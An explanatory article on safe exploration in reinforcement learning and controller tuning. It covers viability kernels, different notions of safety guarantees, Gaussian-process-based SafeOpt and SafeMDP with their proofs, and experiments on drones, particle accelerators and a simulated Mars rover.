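# Safe exploration in learning systems: certified safe sets, penalties and barrier functions

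## Learning by trial when some errors cannot be allowed

Safe exploration is the problem of gathering information by acting, without ever breaking a stated safety limit while learning. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and shifts towards whatever scores well. It also arises in control engineering, where people design the feedback rules that keep motors, aircraft and robots on course, and sometimes let a machine find those rules by trial. In both fields the learner must explore, which sometimes means taking an action that looks inferior in order to learn from the result. As Amodei and colleagues observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a bad guess in an Atari video game loses the agent some points, but in the physical world it may destroy the agent or leave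 it in a state it cannot get out of.

### A robot arm tuned on the real machine

In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) worked with a seven-joint Franka robot arm that had to reach a target position without hitting an obstacle. The arm's controller behaves roughly like a set of springs pulling the hand towards the target, and a few numbers called gains set the springs' stiffness. Weak gains leave the arm sluggish or short of the target, while strong ones bring it there quickly but may swing it past the target and into something. No model matches the arm exactly, so engineers cannot find the best gains by calculation alone, and many still tune them on the hardware after the model-based design. A single trial may take minutes and stress the machine, according to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control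 Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024). *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) reports that many candidate gains cause problems such as instability, violent overshoot or motors stuck at their limit.

θ denotes one setting of the gains. A trial with θ returns a reward f(θ), which measures how well the arm did its task, and a safety measurement g(θ), such as the smallest distance between arm and obstacle. Both readings are noisy. The learner wants the setting with the highest reward among those with g(θ) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. A trial whose safety measurement falls below h is a violation. Nobody knows g at the start, so the learner has to find out about it by running trials, any of which might be a violation.

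Safe learning requires some initial knowledge of which settings are safe, so Baumann and colleagues assume a safe seed, a set of settings that the engineer already knows to be safe. These settings may perform terribly. For the arm, gains that barely move it from its initial position are enough.

To move beyond the seed, the learner also needs some assurance that a small change in the gains will not have an enormous effect. One way to provide it is with a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a function can change: |g(θ) − g(θ′)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖, where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between two settings. Suppose a trial leaves 10 cm of clearance, the threshold is 4 cm, and clearance changes by at most 20 cm per unit of gain. Then, measurement noise aside, every untried setting within 0.3 units of the tested one is safe. If the true constant is 40, only the settings within 0.15 units are certain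 to be safe, and a learner that assumes 20 will treat some settings as safe that may not be. Baumann and colleagues assume L is known and use 1.75 for their arm.

### States, actions and random exploration

A single trial involves many decisions. At each instant the arm is in some state, given by the angles and velocities of its joints, and the controller issues an action, which sets the torques at the motors. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, so fixing the gains fixes the policy. An episode is one run from a starting state until the experimenter resets the system, so each tuning trial is one episode. The states and actions, together with a reward at every step, make up a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, perhaps with some randomness. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the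 expected total reward E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in classical optimal control, the agent does not know beforehand how its actions change the state (Berkenkamp, 2019, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*). Standard exploration methods ignore safety. Epsilon-greedy exploration takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. R-max treats any poorly known action as though it gave the maximum reward, which leads the agent to try what it knows least about. Berkenkamp points out that randomisation works because the agent eventually tries everything, which also makes it likely to break a safety limit at some point. Cleverer schemes may be worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent following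 a coherent bad plan for many steps could do more harm than one acting at random.

### Why checking the next step is not enough

An agent that checks before each action only that the next state is not on a list of forbidden states can still reach a state from which it cannot avoid a forbidden one. Consider a car heading straight for a wall at 20 metres per second, with no room to steer and brakes that slow it by at most b = 8 metres per second every second. From speed v it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which here is 25 metres. At 15 metres from the wall, the car is undamaged and will remain so for the next few states, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. Even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the wall at about 12.6 metres per second. A one-step check detects the problem only when the wall is one step away, and by then every available action leads into it.

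*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses an older idea from viability theory to deal with such cases. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some controller can still avoid failure forever. For the car, it consists of the states whose distance to the wall exceeds v²/2b. A system that leaves the kernel fails within finite time whatever it does next, so the kernel is the largest safe set. Being inside the kernel guarantees only that the system can avoid failure, and a driver who keeps accelerating will still leave it.

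A robot arm must avoid hitting its joint stops, nearby objects and its own body. In *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed in advance the viable sets of joint positions and velocities for a seven-joint Franka arm, meaning those from which the arm can keep avoiding such collisions. They then converted these sets into limits on the acceleration, and hence the torque, that the controller may command. Once the limits allow only viable states, checking one step at a time is enough to keep the arm safe.

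Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that computing the viability kernel exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear systems, which include most robots. Small safe sets are easy to find, since a robot at rest can usually stay at rest, but a controller that must always be able to stop within its short planning horizon moves slowly. They also note that a subset of the viability kernel need not be a set in which the system can remain. From some states in the subset, the only safe path may run through states outside it, and a controller confined to the subset then has no permitted action left. A learner has a more basic difficulty. The car example assumed the value of b, but an agent that has never braked does not know b, and so does not know where its kernel ends.

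When chance affects outcomes, safety can depend on the whole policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, construct a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one both use the same state and the same action, because the danger depends on how often the agent goes there. No list of good and bad states can capture that difference.

### Three promises that go by the name "safe"

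The weakest guarantee limits the expected cost of bad events. Each bad event has a cost c, separate from the reward, and the expected discounted total must not exceed a limit d: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d. A Markov decision process with this additional signal is called a constrained Markov decision process, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the expected-cost limit among the most popular formulations in the field. A stronger guarantee covers the whole run: with probability at least 1 − δ, no violation occurs at any step, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. The strictest guarantee allows no violation on any trajectory. In models with chance, researchers usually write this as safety with probability one. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety guarantees in much the same order and puts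 expected-cost limits on the lowest level, beside methods that merely discourage violations.

Two policies can have the same expected cost but different probabilities of violating a safety constraint. Suppose the cost is the undiscounted number of steps spent in an unsafe state. One policy spends 50 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest. Another spends a single step in an unsafe state in every second episode. Both average 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, but the first violates the constraint in 1% of episodes and the second in 50%. A limit on expected cost can still guarantee a limit on the probability of violation, though the converse does not hold. The probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the formulations, so limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 ensures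 at least a 99% chance of an episode without any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that a suitable choice of cost can make the expected-cost constraint imply the probability constraint, though the two are not equivalent.

It also matters whether the probability applies to a single step or to the whole process. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level with a probability for each time step. If the risks are independent, a 99.9% chance of safety per step leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation. Baumann and colleagues prove a much broader guarantee for the arm, that with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the tuning process respects the limit.

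Berkenkamp distinguishes randomness in the environment, which makes repeated runs of the same experiment differ and which data cannot remove, from ignorance of how the system works, which data can reduce. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) in effect makes a separate promise about each. It sets a budget on expected cost, an average over the randomness, and proves that the agent stays within this budget in each episode with probability 1 − δ, where the probability reflects the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. The guarantee therefore does not rule out violations in individual runs, although the phrase "safe with high probability" might suggest that it does.

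Moldovan and Abbeel think guaranteeing safety with certainty is too strict a requirement for most environments, since there is typically a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. Robust control, an engineering tradition, does offer worst-case guarantees, but only by assuming that disturbances stay within bounds fixed in advance.

### Who needs protecting, and when

Random exploration can damage or injure the agent, the learning system or external entities (García and Fernández, 2015, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*). For the arm, these include its own joints and motors and any person or object within reach. The engineer has to decide which of these the safety measurement tracks, because a torque limit that protects the gearbox may do little to protect a hand in the arm's path.

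García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies where it matters to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two different problems. The first concerns only the finished policy, which a designer can often make safe in a simulator, where a humanoid robot can fall repeatedly without harm. Mestres and colleagues moved policies from simulation to a real humanoid and a small drone without further training, although their method also limits violations during training. The second problem, safe exploration, is keeping every trial safe during learning. As Wendl and colleagues put it, the agent may perform poorly while it learns, but it must be safe in every episode.

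A method can find a solution that satisfies its constraints and still violate them during the search. Baumann and colleagues note that much earlier work on Bayesian optimisation, a family of search methods that need few trials, builds unknown constraints into the search but accepts violations during exploration. Whether violations are tolerable depends on where the learning happens. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, name drones in unknown territory and machines working near people as cases where they are not. Simulation does not remove the problem entirely, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary.

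### How the problem took shape

Control engineers had long known how to keep a system within limits when they had a model of it. Reinforcement learning had strong guarantees for exploration, but these mostly depended on ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel argued in 2012 that most physical systems would break before they had explored much, and that a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot return to its starting state. Their example of safe exploration was a novice learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down again, and for a long while stays low enough that switching off the engine does no harm.

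Their definition follows that example. A policy is safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. The agent must also have enough information to find its way back. In one of their examples, a route home certainly exists, but it is equally likely to be either of two routes and the agent cannot tell which, so they count the trip as unsafe. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient general method is known. They therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, though it may slow exploration, and tested it on simulated Martian terrain among other problems.

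In 2015, García and Fernández surveyed the existing work and divided it into two families. One changes what the agent optimises, for instance by maximising the worst-case return or adding a constraint. The other keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk. They acknowledge that the families overlap, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently.

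In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the subject to a wider audience and called it arguably the most studied of the problems it discussed. It criticized the usual practice of hard-coding an override, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but the designers of an agent running a power grid probably would not. Even a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer, though. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, also from 2016, described tuning controller parameters on a real robot, trial by trial and without a model, while guaranteeing with high probability that no trial would violate the safety constraints.

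Most methods since then have taken one of three approaches. The first allows the agent to act only where its data and some stated assumptions certify that acting is safe, as SafeOpt does. The second subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation, either a fixed amount or one weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts as learning proceeds. The third stops the agent at the constraint boundary, using either a control barrier function to correct unsafe actions before the system carries them out, or a logarithmic barrier, a term in the learning objective that grows without limit as the agent nears the constraint from inside.

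## The case for certified safe sets: acting only where a confidence bound permits it

An engineer who cannot tolerate a single violation needs to know that a setting is safe before trying it. Yanan Sui, Andreas Krause, Felix Berkenkamp and their colleagues argue that a learner can establish this without a model of the machine. It starts from the safe seed, works out from each result which untried settings must also be safe, and tries only those. The settings that pass this test at a given moment form the certified safe set. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later work builds, and proved that with high probability no trial in the whole run breaks the limit.

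Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) argue in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that the alternatives to SafeOpt fall short. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation picks the most informative controller settings, which tend to be far from the starting controller, so it often tries unstable ones early. Gradient methods usually improve the controller step by step, but noise makes the gradients hard to estimate, and the search may end at a local optimum. Robust control needs a model and a bound on that model's errors. SafeOpt needs only the controller's structure, initial settings known to be safe, and an assumption about how smoothly the results vary with the settings.

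This approach also needs few trials. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, point out that an established controller design usually leaves fewer than ten parameters to tune. Tens of experiments may then be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

The case for certified safe sets applies where a safety limit must not be broken. If a crash only means a failed run, an algorithm that accepts a few crashes can explore more aggressively and may find a better policy, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

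### Gaussian process regression

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to predict the results of untried settings. This statistical model gives an estimate and an uncertainty for an unknown function f at every point. Before any trial, it treats the values f(x) and f(x′) at two settings as correlated random numbers with bell-shaped distributions, so if f(x) turns out high, f(x′) probably is too. The kernel, k(x, x′), gives their covariance, which normally shrinks as the settings move apart. The values at any finite collection of settings have a joint Gaussian distribution.

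Each measurement changes the distribution at all the other settings. Suppose the learner has tested x₁, …, xₙ and the noisy readings are y = (y₁, …, yₙ). The rule for conditioning Gaussian variables then gives a new mean and variance at any setting x, here for a model whose mean was zero before any data:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the matrix of covariances between the tested settings, k(x) is the list of covariances between x and each of them, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance σ²(x) starts at k(x, x) and falls with each trial by an amount that depends on which settings were tested, not on the readings.

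With one trial the formulas reduce to simple arithmetic. Suppose the variance before any data is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that s² = 0.01, and the single reading is 1.01. At the tested setting the mean is 1.01/1.01 = 1 and the variance is 1 − 1/1.01, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.1. At other settings, the mean and σ depend on the kernel's length-scale, the distance over which one reading is informative about another setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn kernel, for which the correlation one length-scale away is about 0.48, so the mean there is 0.48 and σ is 0.88. Two length-scales away the mean is 0.14 and σ is 0.99, so the reading gives almost no information about that setting.

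The learner turns the predicted mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) into a confidence interval with lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). A larger multiplier β makes the learner more cautious. (Many of the papers write this multiplier as β^½.) If the model is right, β = 2 gives an interval that contains the true value at one setting, at one time, with a probability of about 95%. SafeOpt needs a stronger guarantee, that with probability at least 1 − δ all its intervals contain the true values, at every setting and after every trial.

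The theory gets this by treating f as one fixed function whose RKHS norm is at most a known number B. Roughly, such a function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel centred on different points, and the norm measures how large the weights are. A function that varies more sharply than the kernel suggests has a large norm. Under this assumption, and with noise that has suitably light tails, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* uses

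β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γ is the information capacity, the most that the number of readings taken so far could reveal about the function if someone had placed them as well as possible. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* notes that this result does not treat f as a random draw. An adversary could choose f, and the intervals would still hold, as long as its norm stayed within B.

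### How SafeOpt picks a trial

In the original version, one function f is both the reward and the safety measurement. For example, a doctor might want the strongest possible muscle response to a stimulus and never one below h. The algorithm works with a finite list of settings, a distance d between them and a known Lipschitz constant L. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the interval at every setting from the Gaussian process, and keep only the part that overlaps with all the earlier intervals. Lower bounds can then only rise and upper bounds can only fall.
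2. Certify every setting x′ for which some already certified x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. This is the earlier calculation for the robot arm, with the lower bound in place of the measured clearance.
3. Find the potential maximizers, the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set. Any of these might be the best setting.
4. Find the potential expanders, the certified settings x for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h at some x′ outside the set. If the truth at x were as good as its upper bound, learning this would certify something new.
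5. Among the maximizers and expanders together, test the setting with the widest interval, and add the reading to the data.

SafeOpt uses the pessimistic lower bound to determine whether a test is allowed (step 2) and the optimistic upper bound to identify where a test might be useful (step 4).

Expanders matter because the best setting may lie beyond a low-reward region. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On each of 100 random functions that fitted the assumptions exactly, they ran both algorithms from 100 different seeds, with 100 trials per run. SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable value on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it did not test low-reward settings at the edge of its safe set, so the set never expanded. Always testing the most uncertain setting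 in the safe set would avoid that problem, but it wastes trials on settings that are neither promising nor useful for expansion.

Using one function to measure both reward and safety is often awkward. A robot's shortest path may score well but run close to an obstacle, where the robot is least safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* therefore models the reward and each safety measurement separately, and certifies a setting only if it passes on all the safety measurements.

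### The safe set in numbers

Let the threshold be h = 0 and the Lipschitz constant L = 2. After the first reading at the seed, x = 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, as in the calculation above. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1 − 2(0.1) = 0.8. Since f can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.8/2 = 0.4 of the seed is certified safe. With β = 6, the lower bound is 0.4 and the radius shrinks to 0.2. With β = 10, the lower bound is 0, so no new settings can be certified.

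Suppose the true function, which the learner is not given, is f(x) = 1 − x to the right of the seed, so the settings are safe up to x = 1. In each round the learner tests the farthest certified setting, since uncertainty is usually greatest at the edge. For simplicity, assume that at each tested setting the mean equals the true value and σ is 0.1.

| Trial | Tested, β = 2 | Lower bound | Safe up to | Tested, β = 6 | Lower bound | Safe up to |
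|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The steps get smaller as f approaches the threshold. With one reading per setting, the set would never grow past 0.8 for β = 2, or past 0.4 for β = 6. Growing it further requires repeated readings, which shrink σ. After the third trial with β = 2, the upper bound on f at setting 0.6 is also 0.6. This is below the seed's lower bound of 0.8, so that setting can no longer be the best. But it is still a potential expander, because if f is as high there as the upper bound allows, every setting up to 0.9 is safe. SafeOpt may test it again for that reason alone.

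Repeated tests can also help the learner with β = 10 to explore. The seed is its only certified setting and a potential expander, so SafeOpt keeps testing it. Four readings reduce σ to about 0.05. If the mean stays at 1, the lower bound rises to 0.5 and the radius to 0.25. A large β therefore need not stop exploration permanently, but each step takes more trials.

### The proof and the theorem

The safety proof is short. Assume that every interval contains the true value at every setting and after every trial, which is the event that β makes at least 1 − δ likely. The proof then goes by induction on the rounds. The seed contains only safe settings by assumption. Now suppose that everything certified up to round t − 1 is safe, and that round t adds x′. Some x in the earlier set must have met the condition in step 2, and so

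f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz assumption, the second holds because the lower bound is valid, and the third is the condition itself. Therefore x′ is also safe. SafeOpt tests only certified settings, so no trial breaks the limit if all the confidence intervals hold simultaneously. The probability that they don't is at most δ for the whole run, and this risk does not build up from trial to trial.

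A learner that stayed at the seed forever would be just as safe. The second half of the theorem concerns what SafeOpt finds. Noise prevents any learner from knowing f exactly, so Sui and colleagues ask which settings a learner could certify if it knew f to within some error ε on the settings it had already certified. Starting from a set S, one step of this process gives

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

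Repeating the step from the seed S₀ until the set stops changing gives the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀), and f*_ε is the highest value of f in it. In the example above with ε = 0.2, the steps reach 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, as in the β = 2 columns of the table.

The theorem makes these assumptions. The function f has Lipschitz constant L and an RKHS norm of at most B. The noise averages zero given everything observed so far, and its size never exceeds a fixed bound. The seed is not empty and all its settings are safe. The multiplier at trial t is

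β_t = √(2B² + 300γ_t ln³(t/δ)),

with γ_t the information capacity for t readings. Let x̂_t be the certified setting with the highest lower bound, which is the algorithm's current recommendation. For any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, let t* be the smallest positive integer with

t* / (β²_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², where C = 8/ln(1 + s⁻²).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

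- f(x_t) ≥ h for every trial t ≥ 1;
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*.

The number of reachable settings, |R̄₀(S₀)|, appears in the bound because the proof proceeds in stages. While the certified set stays the same, the widest interval among the maximizers and expanders keeps shrinking. Once its width is below ε, either the set grows or the learner has already certified everything in R̄_ε(S₀). Each time the set grows, it gains at least one setting from a finite list, so the process must end.

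SafeOpt's result is compared with f*_ε, the best value reachable from the seed, rather than the best safe value anywhere. Suppose f dips below h between two hills and the seed is on the lower one. SafeOpt will find the top of the lower hill, to within ε, and never visit the other. GoSafe, a later method, tries to cross such gaps while keeping a backup controller ready. Sui and colleagues regard f*_ε as the fair standard because no algorithm that learns f only to within ε could certify anything outside R̄_ε(S₀). This seems right for a learner that has only the Lipschitz constant and its own readings. An engineer who knows of a safe setting on the second hill can add it to the seed.

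### What happened on real systems

The theorem's β is rarely small enough to use. In the 2015 formula, with δ = 0.01, ten trials and an information capacity of only 1, the multiplier is above 300. With σ = 0.1, the lower bound would be more than 30 units below the mean, and the example above would need an enormous number of readings to certify its first new setting. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* gives a later formula with much smaller constants, but still warns that it may be impractically conservative in experiments. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a heuristic value instead. They infer the same about the experiments in the original paper, which does not report the exact settings. The successes below therefore show that the procedure can work on hardware, but they do not test the guarantee.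 A β that is too small can allow violations, and this problem is related to whether anyone can know the assumptions in advance.

Stenger and colleagues credit Berkenkamp's quadrotor work with bringing safe Bayesian optimisation to robotics. The task was to move a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 one metre sideways within a five-second trial. Two gains determined how strongly the drone tilted in response to its position error and its speed. Berkenkamp and colleagues gave the algorithm a grid of 10,000 gain pairs, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash. The algorithm started from a single pair, −0.4 and −0.4, which was stable but performed poorly. The team intended the threshold to be slightly below that pair's performance, since a threshold equal to it would have left no room to certify any nearby pair.

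After 30 flights the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight had fallen below the threshold. The first few flights tested gains close to the seed, the next ones tested gains farther away to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the best region. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and the controller is unstable at those gains.

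The experiment used β = 2 instead of the theorem's value. It also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose in practice, and certified any setting whose own lower bound was above the threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* proves that dropping the Lipschitz constant keeps the safety guarantee, provided β is the theorem's value, but loses the proof that the learner explores everything it can reach. Fixing β at a constant has a bigger effect, because it roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run. Even if the model is exactly right, a true value falls below a lower bound with β = 2 about 2.3% of the time, so 30 independent trials with lower bounds exactly at the threshold would have only about an even chance of finishing without a failure. Most of the drone's trials were probably further inside the safe set than that.

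The same paper reports an experiment with a more sophisticated controller, in which the researchers scored each flight by its tracking error and at first defined safety by that score alone. The algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which amplified the measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash. Performance had dropped abruptly where the Gaussian process assumed it would change smoothly, and the tracking error had shown no sign of the drop beforehand. They then added a second safety measurement, the drone's highest angular velocity, with a limit of 0.5 radians per second. This time the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it broke a limit. It then tuned the drone for flying a circle of one metre radius, at speeds raised gradually from 1 to 1.8 metres per second, and tested only safe settings. These flights also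 used a heuristic β. The crash seems to me the most instructive result of the series, because the algorithm worked as designed but tracking error alone was the wrong measure of safety.

Particle accelerators pose the same problem with many more settings. The Swiss Free Electron Laser, SwissFEL, accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses, and operators retune it often. They want the highest pulse energy, but some settings make the beam lose electrons, which can damage equipment over time. SafeOpt checks a grid of settings, which becomes unmanageable beyond about three dimensions. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by running SafeOpt along one line through the settings at a time, with each line passing through the best point so far. Kirschner and colleagues used this method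 to tune up to 40 SwissFEL parameters while keeping to the machine's operating limits. Fiedler and colleagues list this work among those with a heuristic β.

A follow-up added the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator at the same institute, where the beam shuts down if any one loss monitor exceeds its limit. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints on the two machines. Their version limits the size of each step, because the feedback systems that stabilise the beam may not keep up with abrupt changes. It also keeps a safety margin, because the Gaussian process estimates the average loss at a setting, and single readings can exceed the limit even when the average is acceptable. Operators can watch plots of the predicted safe set during the run and adjust the length-scale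 if the model looks wrong. This is sensible, but the theorem assumes a model fixed in advance, and Fiedler and colleagues' general finding about heuristic values of β gives no reason to exempt this work.

The medical evidence is thinner. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded leg-muscle responses to electrical spinal cord stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. The algorithm chose among the recorded configurations and was not used on live animals. It safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while an unrestricted optimiser soon chose configurations below the threshold. In a similar test with stored film ratings, SafeOpt on rare occasions recommended a film below the threshold. Both tests probably used a heuristic β, as noted above.

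Fiedler and colleagues also cite a 2021 application to automated deep brain stimulation, and their statement about heuristics covers it too. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and sensitivity differs between patients, so a safe seed for one patient may not be safe for another. More recently, *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* described a live experiment in six rats. A Gaussian process chose the stimulation strength trial by trial to shorten their reaction times, and it settled on a useful strength in all six. The selection rule balanced exploration against exploitation and was not SafeOpt's, so the theorem's β does not apply. The experiment does show that the loop of measuring, updating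 and choosing again is fast enough to run on a living brain.

### Choosing samples better

Later methods keep the certified safe set but change how the learner chooses its trials. Sui, Zhuang and Yue (2018) introduced StageOpt in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. StageOpt first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it, whereas SafeOpt mixes the two. The paper reports better performance and faster convergence than SafeOpt's on a broad class of safety functions. Expanding in every direction still wastes trials when most of the newly certified settings have low rewards. GoOSE (2019) lets an ordinary optimiser propose a setting, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* describes it as learning about safety only where the search for reward requires it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* replaces the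 expander rule with a direct measure of information, testing the safe setting whose result should reveal most about the safety of others. It works directly from the Gaussian process, without a grid of settings or a separate Lipschitz constant. All three methods still depend on confidence bounds that hold, and they treat a trial as a single choice of settings after which the system starts afresh.

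## Certified exploration when each action changes the situation

SafeOpt can test its certified settings in any order, because the engineer resets the machine between trials. A rover on Mars can examine a patch of ground only by driving there over other patches, which must also be safe, and it must be able to leave afterwards. Even the flat floor of a crater can be unsafe, because the rover may be unable to climb out. Moldovan and Abbeel had included the ability to return in their definition of safety, but their method solves a large linear program at every step, which is slow even for small problems. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines the same requirement with SafeOpt's certified sets in an algorithm called SafeMDP, which needs less computation.

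### Reachability and returnability

SafeMDP assumes a finite number of states and a known, deterministic transition function f, where f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s. The agent does not know the safety value g(s), which must not fall below the threshold h. It can measure g, with some noise, only at states it visits.

Let X be the set of states that the agent may currently enter. A new state s joins X only if it meets three conditions:

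- **Safety.** Some s′ in X has a lower confidence bound l(s′) with l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h. This is SafeOpt's rule, and S denotes all the states that pass it.
- **Reachability.** One action leads to s from a state in X, so s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in X and some action a.
- **Returnability.** From s the agent can get back to X, in any number of steps, by a path that stays inside S.

To find the returnable states, the algorithm starts from X and adds every state in S from which one action leads into the set. It repeats this until the set stops growing.

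A delivery robot works on a loop of one-way streets that runs from A to B to C and back to A. The robot is at A and has certified B, but it knows nothing about C. It must not enter B, because the only way out leads through C. If further readings at A certify C from a distance, B has a safe route back to A and the robot may enter it. C joins the set of permitted states one round later, when it is a single step from a state already in the set. Returnability therefore depends on what the agent has certified as well as on the map.

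The agent must also be able to travel between any two states in the safe seed without leaving it. A single state can serve as the seed if some action lets the agent stay there. From the seed, SafeMDP repeatedly picks the most uncertain state that might enlarge the safe set, travels there by the shortest safe path and takes a reading. The theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, no state on the agent's route violates the limit. After finitely many readings, the agent has also certified every state that a learner knowing g to within ε could certify, reach and leave again.

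Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation, on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill and a crater. The modelled rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25. Over 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe move. A version without the returnability condition soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version, which kept returnability but ignored the slope limit, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. These failures are good evidence that an agent needs both conditions. The test is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the team fixed β at 2, as in the drone experiment, and tuned the Gaussian process to the map's resolution.

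### Pessimistic and optimistic safe sets

SafeMDP maps the safe region but does not maximise reward. SNO-MDP (Wachi and Sui, 2020) first certifies a safe region and then maximises reward inside it. Both algorithms rely on Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the structure of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with an estimator that needs much less computation. The resulting algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, still requires a known model of where each action leads.

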